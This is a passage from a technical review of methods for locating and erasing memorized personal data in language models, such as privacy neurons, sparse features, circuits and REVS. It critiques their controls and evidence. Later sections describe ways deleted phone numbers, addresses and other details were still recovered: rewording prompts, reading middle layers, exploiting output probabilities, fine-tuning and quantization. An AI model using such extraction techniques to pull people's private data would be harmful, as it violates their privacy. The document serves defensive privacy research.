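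Both models first learned the rule and gave correct answers even to the corrupted examples. They later memorized the wrong answers but kept computing the right ones. In the addition model, a logit lens on the third of four layers showed the correct first digit for about half of the corrupted examples, and the wrong digit replaced it only in the last layer. For the questions about people, most components needed for correct reasoning were also needed for memorized answers. Erasing the intermediate step (the identity of Adam's mentor) from the model's internal vectors also made the memorized answers less likely, although a model could in principle memorize the final name without it.

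In the addition model, memorization worked through small changes to existing neurons. One neuron responded to sums in certain ranges both before and after the model memorized the errors, but its activation on the corrupted example 3536 + 4028 = 6108 fell from 2.07 to 0.18. Restoring the earlier activations across a layer removed much of the memorization and left correct addition almost intact.

If personal details work the same way, a privacy neuron could serve an ordinary function and also produce an exception for one person. An employee's email address that breaks the company's usual format would be a close parallel, because the model has to override a rule it has learned. Setting the neuron to zero would then remove its ordinary function and might not even undo the exception, since the memorized answer in the addition example depended on an activation already close to zero. But most phone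 numbers don't contradict a rule, and these models are tiny compared with those in the privacy-neuron studies.

### Does localization show where to edit?

The results on shared neurons came after a broader dispute about locating facts in models. Kevin Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to decide which layers to edit when changing a fact. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "the Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle". It then restores the original internal values in a few layers at a time to see which layers bring that answer back.

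Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the layers identified by tracing are the best ones to edit. Using 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they compared the tracing result for each layer with the success of an edit there. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing was nearly as uninformative when the goal was to erase a fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others, so it can succeed where the fact isn't stored.

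A successful edit is weak evidence of where a model stored PII. This objection applies most clearly to methods that rewrite weights, because training can often find some change that suppresses a phone number. Chang and colleagues reply that deactivation is a stricter test because it can only remove a neuron's contribution, not add a new one. This is a fair point, but a neuron may also matter because it passes on information stored elsewhere. Hase and colleagues also studied whole layers rather than neurons, and facts rather than exact strings.

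Later work has partly defended localization. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that edits succeed less often with random neurons than with selected ones, and that selecting more neurons increases the risk to unrelated memories. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues for editing the layers that look up a fact rather than the components that most affect the output, because editing those components may leave other ways to extract the fact. But Boglioni and colleagues report that Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the success of unlearning was not due to targeting the selected parameters. *LACUNA* supports a position in between. SimNPO stopped a model from producing email addresses without precise localization, but knowing the right weights allowed a very simple method to forget the addresses slightly better and with less damage to general ability.

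### What do knowledge neurons store?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, questioned whether the neurons that Dai and colleagues had found store facts. They ran the same search in BERT on a point of grammar, the agreement between words like "this" or "those" and the noun that follows, and it worked as well as it had for facts. The search found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that", and another for the plural "these" and "those". Deactivating these neurons changed the probabilities of the words, but such edits rarely changed which answer the model ranked first.

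Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward neurons store "token expression patterns", not knowledge. They argue that a model that knows a fact should be able to use it in other forms. For example, if an edit makes the model say that the capital of Canada is Rome, the model should also say that Rome is the capital of Canada when asked which country has Rome as its capital. The editing methods they tested often failed such checks.

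This criticism matters less for privacy than for knowledge, since a leaked phone number is a token pattern that does harm whether or not the model represents whose it is. The criticism is more serious for the claim that privacy neurons are specific to personal information, because the same search also finds neurons for "this" and "those". A high attribution score therefore can't show on its own that a neuron stores one person's number.

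## Do sparse features, directions or circuits isolate personal information better than neurons?

Sparse features and circuits sometimes reduce leakage with less damage than neuron edits, but no experiment has shown that they isolate the memorized details of particular people. In the most carefully controlled test, from 2026, a feature clearly outperformed random directions of the same size in only one of 36 cases, and that feature probably handles names in general.

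### Why one neuron may serve many concepts

Deactivating a neuron is a precise edit only if the neuron has a single role. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) points out that Gemma-2-2B learned from about 2 trillion tokens but has fewer than 250,000 feed-forward neurons, too few for every fact to have its own.

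A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction (a particular combination of activations across many neurons) and uses more directions than it has neurons.

Suppose a model has two neurons and represents phone numbers by the direction (0.6, 0.8) and dates by (0.8, −0.6). Setting the first neuron to zero leaves 64% of the phone-number signal but only 36% of the date signal, so an edit aimed at phone numbers would harm dates more. Removing the phone-number direction would eliminate that signal and leave dates untouched, because the two directions are at right angles. But two neurons cannot hold a third direction at right angles to both, and in general, when a model has more concepts than neurons, removing one concept disturbs others at least slightly.

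Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find such directions. An SAE converts a model's internal vector h into a much longer list of feature activations z, sets all but the largest few to zero, and rebuilds the vector from the rest:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b.

Here each dᵢ is a fixed direction and b is a constant. The formula has the same form as a feed-forward block's, with features in place of neurons. Deactivating feature i removes zᵢdᵢ. Since only a few features can be active at once, researchers hope that each will represent one concept.

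Cutting one connection in a circuit blocks a component's output to only one later part of the model, whereas deactivating a neuron blocks its output to all of them. A component with several roles can therefore keep most of those roles when a single connection is cut.

### Sparse features and email addresses

In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Razi and colleagues (2025) used sparse features to stop models from revealing email addresses. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama 2 7B on the Enron emails, then asked for the addresses of 3,300 people, using four prompt templates for each person. Gemma gave the correct address for 5.15% of the 13,200 prompts, or about 680.

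To choose a layer, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell texts with an email address from texts without one. The probe was most accurate at layer 9 of Gemma, at 94.7%, but it reached 91.5% at even the worst layer, so these results give little reason to prefer one layer over another. A probe can also succeed by detecting the "@" sign, which doesn't require the model to have memorized an address.

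They then trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 9, allowing at most 512 to be active at a time. Using 1,538 Enron texts, they ranked the features by their activation on email addresses. They tried zeroing the top features and steering, which shifts the active features away from a pattern typical of texts with email addresses. Both interventions apply only to the last token at each step of generation.

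For comparison, they applied the same interventions without the SAE. They call this a neuron-level intervention, but it acts on the 2,304 coordinates of the vector passed between layers, not on the feed-forward neurons that DEPN deactivates. The table shows results for Gemma, with accuracy averaged over three question-answering tests.

| Intervention | Leakage, features | Accuracy, features | Leakage, coordinates | Accuracy, coordinates |
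|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.52% | 5.15% | 58.77% |
| Zeroing 100 | 3.72% | 58.54% | 4.58% | 58.10% |
| Zeroing 1,000 | 0.03% | 58.25% | 2.83% | 58.07% |
| Zeroing 2,000 | 0.01% | 58.05% | 0.01% | 55.40% |
| Steering with a probe on the top units | 0.00% | 58.19% | 0.03% | 58.07% |
| Steering by the average difference | 0.00% | 56.60% | 0.00% | 57.25% |

Steering with a probe on the top features cut leakage from 5.15% to 0.0% and kept 99.4% of the original accuracy. Zeroing 1,000 features did almost as well, leaving about four successful prompts, while zeroing 1,000 coordinates left more than half of the leakage.

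The comparison is uneven, though. A thousand features are 1.5% of the SAE's total, but 1,000 coordinates are 43% of the model's vector and 2,000 are 87%. With 87% of that vector set to zero, Gemma still scored 55.4% on the tests. The tests therefore seem insensitive to this kind of edit, perhaps because it changes only the last token and later layers can still use the earlier ones. If so, the small accuracy losses from editing SAE features are weak evidence that those edits are harmless.

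The SAE also didn't help in every comparison. When Frikha and colleagues steered by the average difference between texts with and without email addresses, the version without the SAE reached zero leakage with higher accuracy. In Llama 2 7B, zeroing 50 SAE features reduced leakage from about 3% to 1.70%, while zeroing 50 coordinates reduced it to 1.27%. With 2,000 units zeroed, the SAE gave slightly lower leakage and slightly higher accuracy.

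They didn't include a random control, but one of their checks comes close. Running the vector at layer 20 of Gemma through an SAE, without deactivating any features, lowered leakage from 5.15% to 3.27%. They interpret this as a sign that PII features are less prominent at that layer. A simpler explanation is that the SAE rebuilds the vector imperfectly, and the errors make exact email addresses harder to reproduce. If so, an untargeted disturbance removed more than a third of the leakage.

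The features that worked are probably not specific to individual people. Frikha and colleagues chose the features without using the test addresses, yet the edit stopped those addresses from leaking. Leakage still fell to 0.05% when they chose 1,000 features using only 1% of the texts, or about 15 texts. The top 1,000 may include most of the 512 or fewer features that are active when the model writes any email address.

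Chen, Cao and colleagues compared features more directly with feed-forward neurons. They taught Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, and then tried to erase them. The neuron method set all the output weights of selected neurons to zero. Their own method, FeatureErase, used SAE features to select individual weights.

| Share of questions | 2B, features | 2B, neurons | 9B, features | 9B, neurons |
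|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, no longer answered | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Private but reworded, no longer answered | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated, answered correctly | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

FeatureErase did better than neuron removal on all three measures, most clearly on reworded questions. After neuron removal, the models still answered at least three quarters of the reworded private questions, yet got about four fifths of the unrelated ones wrong. They may have known few of the unrelated answers before the edit, and without a score from that point it is hard to judge how much damage either method did. FeatureErase also makes finer changes than removing whole neurons, so its advantage may come more from the size of its edits than from the features. Zeroing the same number of individual weights, chosen from the selected neurons, would help separate these two explanations.

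### Circuits and shared directions

In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues looked for the connections that carry personal information between parts of a model. They fine-tuned six small models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3-1.7B, on the court records. For each of three types of information, names, locations and race (in practice often nationality), they took 1,000 passages and made a second version of each with the detail replaced, such as "Berlin" with "New York".

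They scored each connection using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. This method takes the difference in the sending component's output between the two versions and multiplies it by a gradient that estimates how much this difference affects the prediction. They kept the top 5% or 1% of connections for each kind of PII, then selected the connections shared by all three kinds. They set these to zero or to their average value, and neither option was consistently better.

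To measure leakage, Hughes and colleagues sampled text without a prompt and counted names, locations and nationalities from the training records, leaving out any that the original model already produced. Recall is the share of the training PII that appeared. In GPT-2 Large, editing circuits lowered recall from about 11% to 1.8% and raised perplexity by less than one point. APNEAP, the neuron-shifting method of Wu and colleagues, lowered recall only to 7.1%. In Llama 3.2 1B, APNEAP didn't lower it. How much circuit editing helps is uncertain, because the abstract of *PATCH* gives a reduction in recall of up to 65% and the results section gives 80% to 86%.

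Precision, the share of the generated PII that came from the training records, also fell by 40% to 90%. This is encouraging because precision would have stayed about the same if the models had produced fewer names of every kind, as seems to have happened with JEPA-PRUNE. But general disturbances tend to harm memorized text more than other text, so cutting random connections might also lower precision. Hughes and colleagues don't report testing this.

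They conclude that different kinds of PII use mostly the same attention heads but different connections. Between any two kinds, the circuits overlapped by 54% to 96% for components and 23% to 50% for connections. They call the overlap in connections minimal, but they calculate it by dividing the number of shared connections by the number of distinct connections in the two circuits combined. If two equally large circuits overlap by 25% on this measure, each shares 40% of its connections with the other. If each circuit contained a random 5% of the model's connections, the overlap would be only about 2.6%. The circuits therefore share many connections, though some of these may matter for any text.

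The most influential heads differ between models. In GPT-2 Medium they are spread over layers 14 to 16. Llama 3.2 1B has a few strong heads, mostly in later layers, while both Qwen3 models rely heavily on layer 0 and on head 9 of layer 11. Hughes and colleagues averaged these scores over the three kinds of PII, so the scores don't show which heads matter most for names, locations or race.

Some of the structure behind PII leakage may be simpler than a circuit. Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) found in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* that a single direction per layer can change how much PII a model produces across many prompts. The proportion of real training data in the PII used to find a direction had no consistent effect on how well it worked, which suggests that memorized and invented details share the same direction.

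### A control that matches the size of the disturbance

Random directions are a fair control only if removing them disturbs the model as much as deactivating the selected features does. In a test on ordinary facts, Chen, Cao and colleagues lowered the probability of the correct answer by 73% to 78% when they deactivated SAE features, but by only 3% to 5% when they removed random directions. However, they had chosen features with high activations, and a random direction usually captures only a tiny part of a vector, so removing one probably changed the vector much less than deactivating the features did.

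Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, controlled for this difference. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on synthetic clinical notes that ended with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. They trained SAEs at three layers of each model, about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. This gave 36 combinations of model, layer and kind of PII.

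For each combination, they used 10 invented patients to choose a feature. Among the features that were highly active near the PII, they picked the one whose suppression most lowered the PII's log-probability. They then tested it on 50 other patients, using nine prompt formats, including Korean and JSON.

If z is the feature's activation and d its direction, the intervention changes the model's vector h to

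h′ = h − 2zd.

Subtracting zd once would remove the feature, so subtracting it twice reverses the feature. The control subtracts a vector of the same length in a random direction at the same tokens. Lee and colleagues averaged the control results over three random directions.

They measured leakage by the average log-probability of the PII tokens and by a rank score, which is the sum of log₂(rank) over those tokens. A name whose three tokens rank 1, 2 and 4 scores 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 bits. To pass, a feature had to lower the log-probability by at least 0.3, which reduces a token's probability by about a quarter, and raise the rank score by at least one bit. Both changes also had to be at least five times as large as those from random directions, which means a random share of at most 20%. DEPN's main result has a random share of 53% and would fail this requirement, though DEPN uses a different measure.

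Of the 36 combinations, 17 pass on log-probability alone, but only one passes all the criteria, or three if the required ratio is lowered from five to two. In 8 of the 17, random directions lowered the log-probability more than the selected feature did. The other 19 failed the log-probability test because suppressing the feature had too little effect or made the PII more likely. In two of those 19, the feature wasn't active at all on the test prompts. The 35 failures therefore don't all show that a random direction works as well as the selected feature.

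Random directions may be a flawed control because they can push the vector into a region the model never normally uses. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second control for four of the combinations, all of them names. They replaced the random direction with the directions of 20 other features from the same SAE, again at the same size. The table shows the results for these four and accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

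| Names in | Change in log-probability, selected feature | Change, random directions | SAE directions stronger than the selected one | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | 0 of 20 | 61.0% → 61.5% |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | 14 of 20 | Not tested |
| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | 2 of 20 | 71.5% → 48.5% |
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.81 | −7.52 | 20 of 20 | 67.5% → 45.0% |

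The feature at layer 16 of Llama passes every test. Suppressing it reduced the probability of a name token by about 65% on average, while suppressing random directions had almost no effect, and this difference held in all nine prompt formats. Suppressing the feature did not harm general ability, but it gave only modest protection, raising the rank score by 1.5 bits.

This feature also probably has nothing to do with memorized names. Lee and colleagues made sure that none of the test patients' names, IDs, phone numbers or email addresses occurred in the fine-tuning data, so the models could not have memorized these patients' records. The log-probabilities mainly measure how readily the models produce plausible names and numbers. Passing the test shows that one feature selectively affects names, but not that it affects the memory of particular names.

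### When random directions do more

At layer 20 of Gemma, the selected feature lowered the log-probability of all four kinds of PII less than random directions did, which Lee and colleagues call a random-dominant effect. The ratio of the two effects was 0.37 for names, 0.27 for phone numbers, 0.14 for IDs and 0.09 for email addresses. For names, random directions had the larger effect for all 50 patients and in 439 of the 450 combinations of patient and prompt format. The edit also lowered MMLU accuracy by 22.5 points, but it would have looked successful if Lee and colleagues had measured only log-probability.

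Lee and colleagues don't identify the cause. One possibility is that subtracting vectors of equal length doesn't always cause equal disturbance. Suppose h has length 10 and its component along the selected direction is 8. Subtracting 16 in that direction changes the component to −8, and the vector still has length 10. Subtracting 16 at right angles to h gives a vector of length 19, most of which is unrelated to the original content. Reversing a feature that makes up a large part of the vector may therefore do less harm than subtracting the same length in another direction, even if the feature contributes to names. Removing the feature once instead of reversing it would make the disturbance smaller, but Lee and colleagues found that random directions had the larger effect even then.

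At layer 18 of Qwen, by contrast, the selected feature had a larger effect than random directions when its contribution was subtracted once or twice, but a smaller effect when it was subtracted three or more times.

The other failure is that the search selected the same feature for all four kinds of PII at three of the nine layers tested: layer 20 of Gemma, layer 8 of Llama and layer 9 of Qwen. None of the 12 combinations of these layers and kinds of PII passes.

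The shared feature in Llama has nearly the same average activation on every kind of PII, between 6.77 and 7.04. Yet suppressing it lowered the log-probability of names by 4.57 and that of the other kinds by only about 1.96. In Qwen, suppressing the shared feature lowered the log-probability of names by 1.92 but raised that of email addresses by 1.11. Lee and colleagues argue that such differences are inconsistent with a feature that simply marks PII. Their inference isn't certain, because the format of an ID or phone number makes some of its tokens easy to predict, so suppression could affect them less than it affects names.

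The second control gives a clearer reason to doubt the shared feature in Llama. For names, the feature had more than twice the effect of random directions, but 14 of the 20 other SAE directions had a larger effect than it did. Directions that the model uses can evidently do more damage than random ones, so having a larger effect than random directions isn't enough to show that a feature is special.

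### The mediation study

The main experiment used log-probability both to choose features and to test them. To avoid this circularity, Lee and colleagues ran a second study that chose features by how often they were active just before the PII. They picked five features for each of the 36 combinations and tested each feature on 50 pairs of texts, for 9,000 runs in total. The texts in each pair were identical except that one contained the original PII and the other a substitute.

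They define the total effect as the difference in the log-probability of the original PII between the two texts. They then deactivate a feature in the original text, at the token just before the PII, and measure how much of the difference is left. They divide this by what is left after a random disturbance of the same size, and count a ratio between 0.5 and 2 as indistinguishable from random. The total effect was large enough to analyse for 150 features, and 146 of them fell in this range.

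This result is much weaker than it sounds because the ratio compares what remains after each intervention, not what each removes. If deactivating a feature and applying a random disturbance both change nothing, the ratio is 1.

The random disturbance removed almost none of the effect. For email addresses, the total effect in Llama was 3.560, and 3.559 remained after the disturbance. In Qwen, it was 2.466 both before and after. In Gemma, the total effect was 2.580, and on average 2.504 remained after deactivating a selected feature and 2.574 after a random disturbance. The selected features removed more than ten times as much as the random disturbances (0.076 versus 0.006), but all 15 counted as indistinguishable from random because almost the whole effect remained either way. A feature would have had to remove roughly half of the effect to count as different.

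The result is thus evidence that single features account for little of the effect, but it doesn't show that selected and random directions work equally well. The exception was names in Gemma, where 4 of the 15 features stood out. On average, deactivating a feature there reduced the effect from 0.609 to 0.408, while random disturbances raised it slightly, to 0.649.

The design also makes it hard for any feature to stand out. The two texts are identical up to the PII, so the feature has the same activation in both and can't transmit the difference between them. For the same reason, the first token of the original PII is equally likely in both texts. The total effect must come from later tokens, which the model predicts after seeing part of either the original PII or the substitute.

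This also casts doubt on the claim that the large total effect for email addresses indicates memorization. These addresses were not in the fine-tuning data, and because they are built from the patients' names, a model can often predict the rest of an address from its first few characters. The study therefore provides little evidence about where models store memorized details. A better version would use records that the model had memorized and intervene at several tokens.

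### From single features to groups of neurons

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one feature at a time, on synthetic records and at three layers per model. They also used only one size of SAE, with 32 features active at once. These limits affect the comparison with *PrivacyScalpel*, which needed about 1,000 features to stop nearly all the leakage. If the model spreads the information over many features, suppressing one may do little even when suppressing them together works. Comparing groups of features with randomly chosen groups would be more informative than testing more single features.

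Lee and colleagues tested no neurons, so the result also doesn't show that privacy neurons fail. Most neuron studies deactivate hundreds of neurons at once, setting them to zero instead of reversing their contribution.

The same control is relevant to neuron studies, because none so far reports matching its random neurons by activation size. In Gemma-2-2B, JEPA-PRUNE's neurons still outperform a random set four times as large, and the larger number may make up for some of the difference in activation size. A direct test would measure each privacy neuron's contribution aᵢvᵢ, leave it in place, and subtract a vector of the same length along the output vector of another neuron in the same layer. If this reduced leakage as much as removing the privacy neurons' contributions, the size of the disturbance would matter more than the choice of neurons.

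## Is the information gone once the neurons are deactivated?

Some of the information usually remains. Deactivating privacy neurons makes a personal detail harder to extract with the prompt used to find the neurons, but other prompts may work almost as well as before. Researchers have also recovered information from a model's middle layers and output probabilities after related methods had edited the model's weights to delete it.

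Deactivating neurons can reduce leakage by removing the information or by blocking one route to it. Suppose a model has learned a phone number from emails that give it after the words "Contact me at". If the selected neurons store the digits, deactivating them should make the number hard to extract with any prompt. If they only connect those words to digits stored elsewhere, the prompt "My phone number is" may still produce the number. Such neurons would count as privacy neurons because they contribute to the output, even though they would store nothing about the person.

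By a strict standard, a personal detail is removed only if it is no easier to extract than from a model never trained on it. DEPN's main result falls well short of this. After the edit, the model still ranked the true phone numbers about 300 times closer to the top than did the BERT model that had not been trained on the Enron emails. General knowledge of Enron phone numbers, such as common area codes, probably explains only a small part of this gap.

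### Asking for the number in other words

Wu and colleagues tested whether DEPN's protection carries over to other prompts. They took phone numbers that all followed "Contact me at" in the training data, applied DEPN, and measured exposure with that prompt and five others.

| Prompt | Exposure before | Exposure after | Drop in bits | Rank multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact me at | 12.52 | 9.77 | 2.75 | 6.7 |
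| Contact me at : | 11.20 | 9.40 | 1.80 | 3.5 |
| Contact me: | 12.50 | 9.68 | 2.82 | 7.1 |
| Call me at | 12.31 | 11.82 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| My phone number is | 13.41 | 12.96 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| You can call me at | 13.04 | 12.84 | 0.20 | 1.1 |

Exposure fell for every prompt, which Wu and colleagues interpret as robustness, but the table supports at least as well the opposite reading, that the protection depends on the prompt's wording. Exposure fell by 1.8 to 2.8 bits for the three prompts that begin with "Contact me", but by half a bit or less for the other three. After the edit, "My phone number is" still gave an exposure of 12.96 bits, more than the training prompt had given before the edit, so the edit would do little to stop an attacker who used that wording.

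The simplest explanation is that the selected neurons respond to "contact me" and that the model can produce the digits without them. Other neurons could still store the digits, and DEPN would tend to miss them if it scored neurons only with the training prompt. The test also has no random control, and the average exposures are below the 15-bit threshold for memorized numbers.

Rewording also defeated most of the protection when Chen, Cao and colleagues removed neurons from Gemma-2-2B.

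### Answers that remain in the middle layers

A model builds up its answer over many layers, so an edit near the end can change the output while earlier layers still produce the original answer. This is a particular concern for DEPN, which selected neurons mostly in the last three layers of BERT.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, looked for such leftovers after editing facts in GPT-J. They used ROME, Kevin Meng and colleagues' method for rewriting one layer's feed-forward weights, to make the model give a meaningless reply instead of the answer. By the usual measure, the edits were over 99% successful. They then collected up to 20 candidate answers from the middle layers and counted the fact as recovered if the true answer was among them. Allowing several guesses is reasonable for privacy, since someone with 20 possible phone numbers for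 a person can try them all.

They recovered 38% of the deleted facts this way, and 18% with only one guess. Rephrasing the question and sampling answers recovered 29% without access to the model's internals. With MEMIT, a related method that spreads the edit over several layers, recovery from the middle layers reached 89% on a second set of facts.

Patil and colleagues also tried to close these gaps. Making the middle layers' predictions as uncertain as possible reduced recovery of the answer from those layers to 2.4%, but rephrasing the question still recovered 28%. Including paraphrases in the edit protected only against those exact paraphrases, unless the edit was strong enough to damage related facts. The facts were general knowledge with one-token answers, so the percentages may not apply to phone numbers. Still, the study shows that a model can retain an answer that has been suppressed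 at the output, or even in every layer for one question.

### REVS: lowering a secret's rank

*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) applied these lessons to personal details. Like the method of Hakimi and colleagues, it changes a neuron's output vector vᵢ instead of its activation.

1. Choose the two rarest tokens of the secret. In "lewis.david@email.com", these are "wis" and "avid". Without them, the model can't produce the full address.
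2. For each token, find the layers whose feed-forward output ranks it highly among all the tokens in the vocabulary.
3. In each of these layers, take the most active neurons and pick the one whose output vector promotes the token most.
4. Convert that output vector into a score for every token, replace the target token's score with a low one, and convert the scores back into a vector. The conversion back is inexact, so repeat with a higher or lower score until the token's rank is close to a chosen value. For GPT-J this is about 37,500th out of 50,400.
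5. Edit further neurons in the layer until the token's rank in the layer's output is low enough, or until a limit is reached.

The limit is 30 neurons per layer for GPT-J and up to 130 for Llama 3 8B. If REVS reached the limit in all 28 layers of GPT-J for both tokens, it would make 1,680 edits for one email address. The actual number is probably much lower, but the paper's "small subset of neurons" could still mean hundreds per secret.

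Ashuach and colleagues tested REVS on 288 email addresses that GPT-J had memorized in pretraining, and on 205 email addresses and 203 web addresses that Llama 3 8B had memorized in the same way. They also fine-tuned both models on invented social security numbers. They compared REVS with six other methods, including MEMIT, constrained fine-tuning, and Patil and colleagues' "head projection" defence, which pushes the answer out of the top ranks in the middle layers.

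The table compares REVS with the two best alternatives for each model on email addresses. The output score is the rank of the lower-ranked of the two target tokens, capped at 100, so a score of 100 means that at least one of them has left the top 100. The next column gives the same score for the layer that reveals the most. The last column gives the share of other memorized addresses that the model still reproduces exactly.

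| Model | Method | Output score | Weakest layer | Other addresses kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | REVS | 97.2 | 81.1 | 69.0% |
| | Head projection | 82.6 | 82.6 | 75.6% |
| | MEMIT | 88.2 | 79.6 | 58.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | REVS | 59.7 | 59.7 | 65.7% |
| | Constrained fine-tuning | 53.0 | 53.0 | 49.3% |
| | MEMIT | 63.6 | 63.6 | 24.8% |

In GPT-J, REVS hid the addresses almost completely at the output but less well in the middle layers, so part of the suppression happened in the later layers. In Llama, the middle layers revealed no more than the output did, but the output still revealed a lot. Its average of 59.7 means that both target tokens stayed in the top 100 for at least 40% of the addresses. REVS also stopped the models from reproducing about a third of the addresses it was supposed to leave alone.

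REVS's results on rephrasing are more encouraging than DEPN's. Each social security number appeared in five sentences, of which REVS used only one. In Llama, the output score was 98.9 for that sentence and 89.7 for the other four. In GPT-J, REVS's score fell from almost 100 to 80.2, and MEMIT's from 98.5 to 61.2. Editing the neurons that promote the digits therefore seems to block more ways of eliciting the number than editing neurons that respond to a particular wording.

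REVS still doesn't erase a person's record. It changes two tokens of the secret and leaves the rest in place. In some of the published examples, the edited model replaced the original address with a different one for the same person, which could also be real.

### Zeroing the same neurons

Ashuach and colleagues also tried zeroing neurons in GPT-J, as DEPN does, instead of editing their output vectors.

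| Neurons zeroed | Output score | Other addresses kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 31.9% |
| 2 | 26.3 | 9.7% |
| 5 | 73.8 | 0% |

These counts probably apply to each layer and token, so the totals would be much larger. Zeroing destroyed the model's memory of other addresses before it hid the target ones. The REVS scores printed next to these results appear to come from a different table, but in another test in the same setting, REVS had an output score of 96.1 and kept 61.8% of other addresses. The neurons that promote one person's address evidently help to produce many others, and only a small part of each neuron's output is specific to that address.

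The choice of neurons mattered for REVS. Its combined score for hiding the targets and keeping the rest was 75.2 with its own selection, 71.1 with a gradient-based selection, and 0 with random neurons. Zeroing random neurons, however, produced about half of DEPN's effect. This fits the idea that random deactivation works mainly by disturbing the model, since a REVS edit to an irrelevant neuron disturbs the model very little.

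### Traces in the output probabilities

Even a model's final probabilities can reveal a detail that the model no longer writes. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B on the records of 400 invented people, including birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers. They then used five methods to retrain the models to forget selected details.

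One of the methods seemed to remove the postcodes completely, and the model answered with nonsense, but Hu and colleagues still recovered about 97% of the information. They could do this because the training had made the correct characters so unlikely that they stood out. The postcode test covered only five people, though the tests on birth years and blood types covered 20 and gave similar results. Another method, which taught the model to say that it didn't know, appeared to suppress 82% of the birth-year information in DeepSeek-7B, but only 3% stayed hidden when the researchers restricted the answers to plausible years.

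Hu and colleagues ran the same recovery on a model trained without the selected records, and it did no better than chance. This control makes their result convincing, and studies of privacy neurons would benefit from it too. Hu and colleagues didn't test neuron deactivation, which doesn't inherently tend to make the right answer the least likely one. The learned mask of Chen and colleagues may be more vulnerable to this recovery, because its training also rewards ever lower probabilities for the PII.

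### After further fine-tuning

Shaaban and Elmahallawy warn that pruned information "may resurface after further fine-tuning or quantization". No one appears to have published a test of whether either one restores information after privacy neurons are deactivated, so the evidence comes from other kinds of models and edits.

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that personally identifiable information (PII) that researchers could not extract at one stage of training sometimes became extractable after fine-tuning on other people's PII. The paper calls this assisted memorization. A model may therefore still hold traces of a detail that researchers fail to extract.

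*Sleeping Secrets* (2026) found that fine-tuning GPT-2, OPT and Qwen3 models on text they had generated raised recovery of private associations by 6 to 21 percentage points. The effect persisted even when that text contained none of the target answers, but it weakened sharply for random pairings of people and details, and after explicit unlearning. Phone numbers are paired with people almost at random, so they may be harder to recover than email addresses based on a person's name.

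Whether a deactivated neuron can recover depends partly on how the researcher switches it off. Holding its activation aᵢ at zero stops it from affecting the output during any later training. JEPA-PRUNE instead sets the output weights vᵢ to zero. The two methods have the same effect at first, but with zeroed weights the neuron still responds to the same text, and further training can give it a new output vector. Fine-tuning the model after each kind of deactivation would help to locate the information. If leakage returned even with the neurons held at zero, and the new training text didn't supply the information, it must have remained elsewhere in the model.

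### After quantization

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantization can undo unlearning. Across methods designed to preserve general ability, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after quantization to 4 bits. The tests used news articles and the Harry Potter books.

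Their explanation is that unlearning changes the weights so little that rounding removes the change. The gap between neighbouring rounded values is

step = (largest absolute weight in the block) / 2^(bits − 1).

If the largest weight is 0.8, 4-bit quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.29, both values round to 0.3, so the quantized model behaves as if the unlearning had never happened.

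Personal details seem less prone to this. In tests by Hu and colleagues, 4-bit quantization alone changed the measured forgetting of birth years and social insurance numbers by at most three percentage points. They attribute the difference to the nature of private information. Their learning rates, at least 20 times those typical of the earlier unlearning benchmarks, may also have produced changes too large for rounding to erase. Quantization even made some hidden numbers harder to recover from the output probabilities, perhaps because rounding obscured the remaining traces.

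Quantization should not restore a zeroed neuron, because zero rounds to zero. It could more easily undo smaller edits, such as those REVS makes to output vectors. Shaaban and Elmahallawy's use of 4-bit base models doesn't test this, because the models were quantized before they were pruned.
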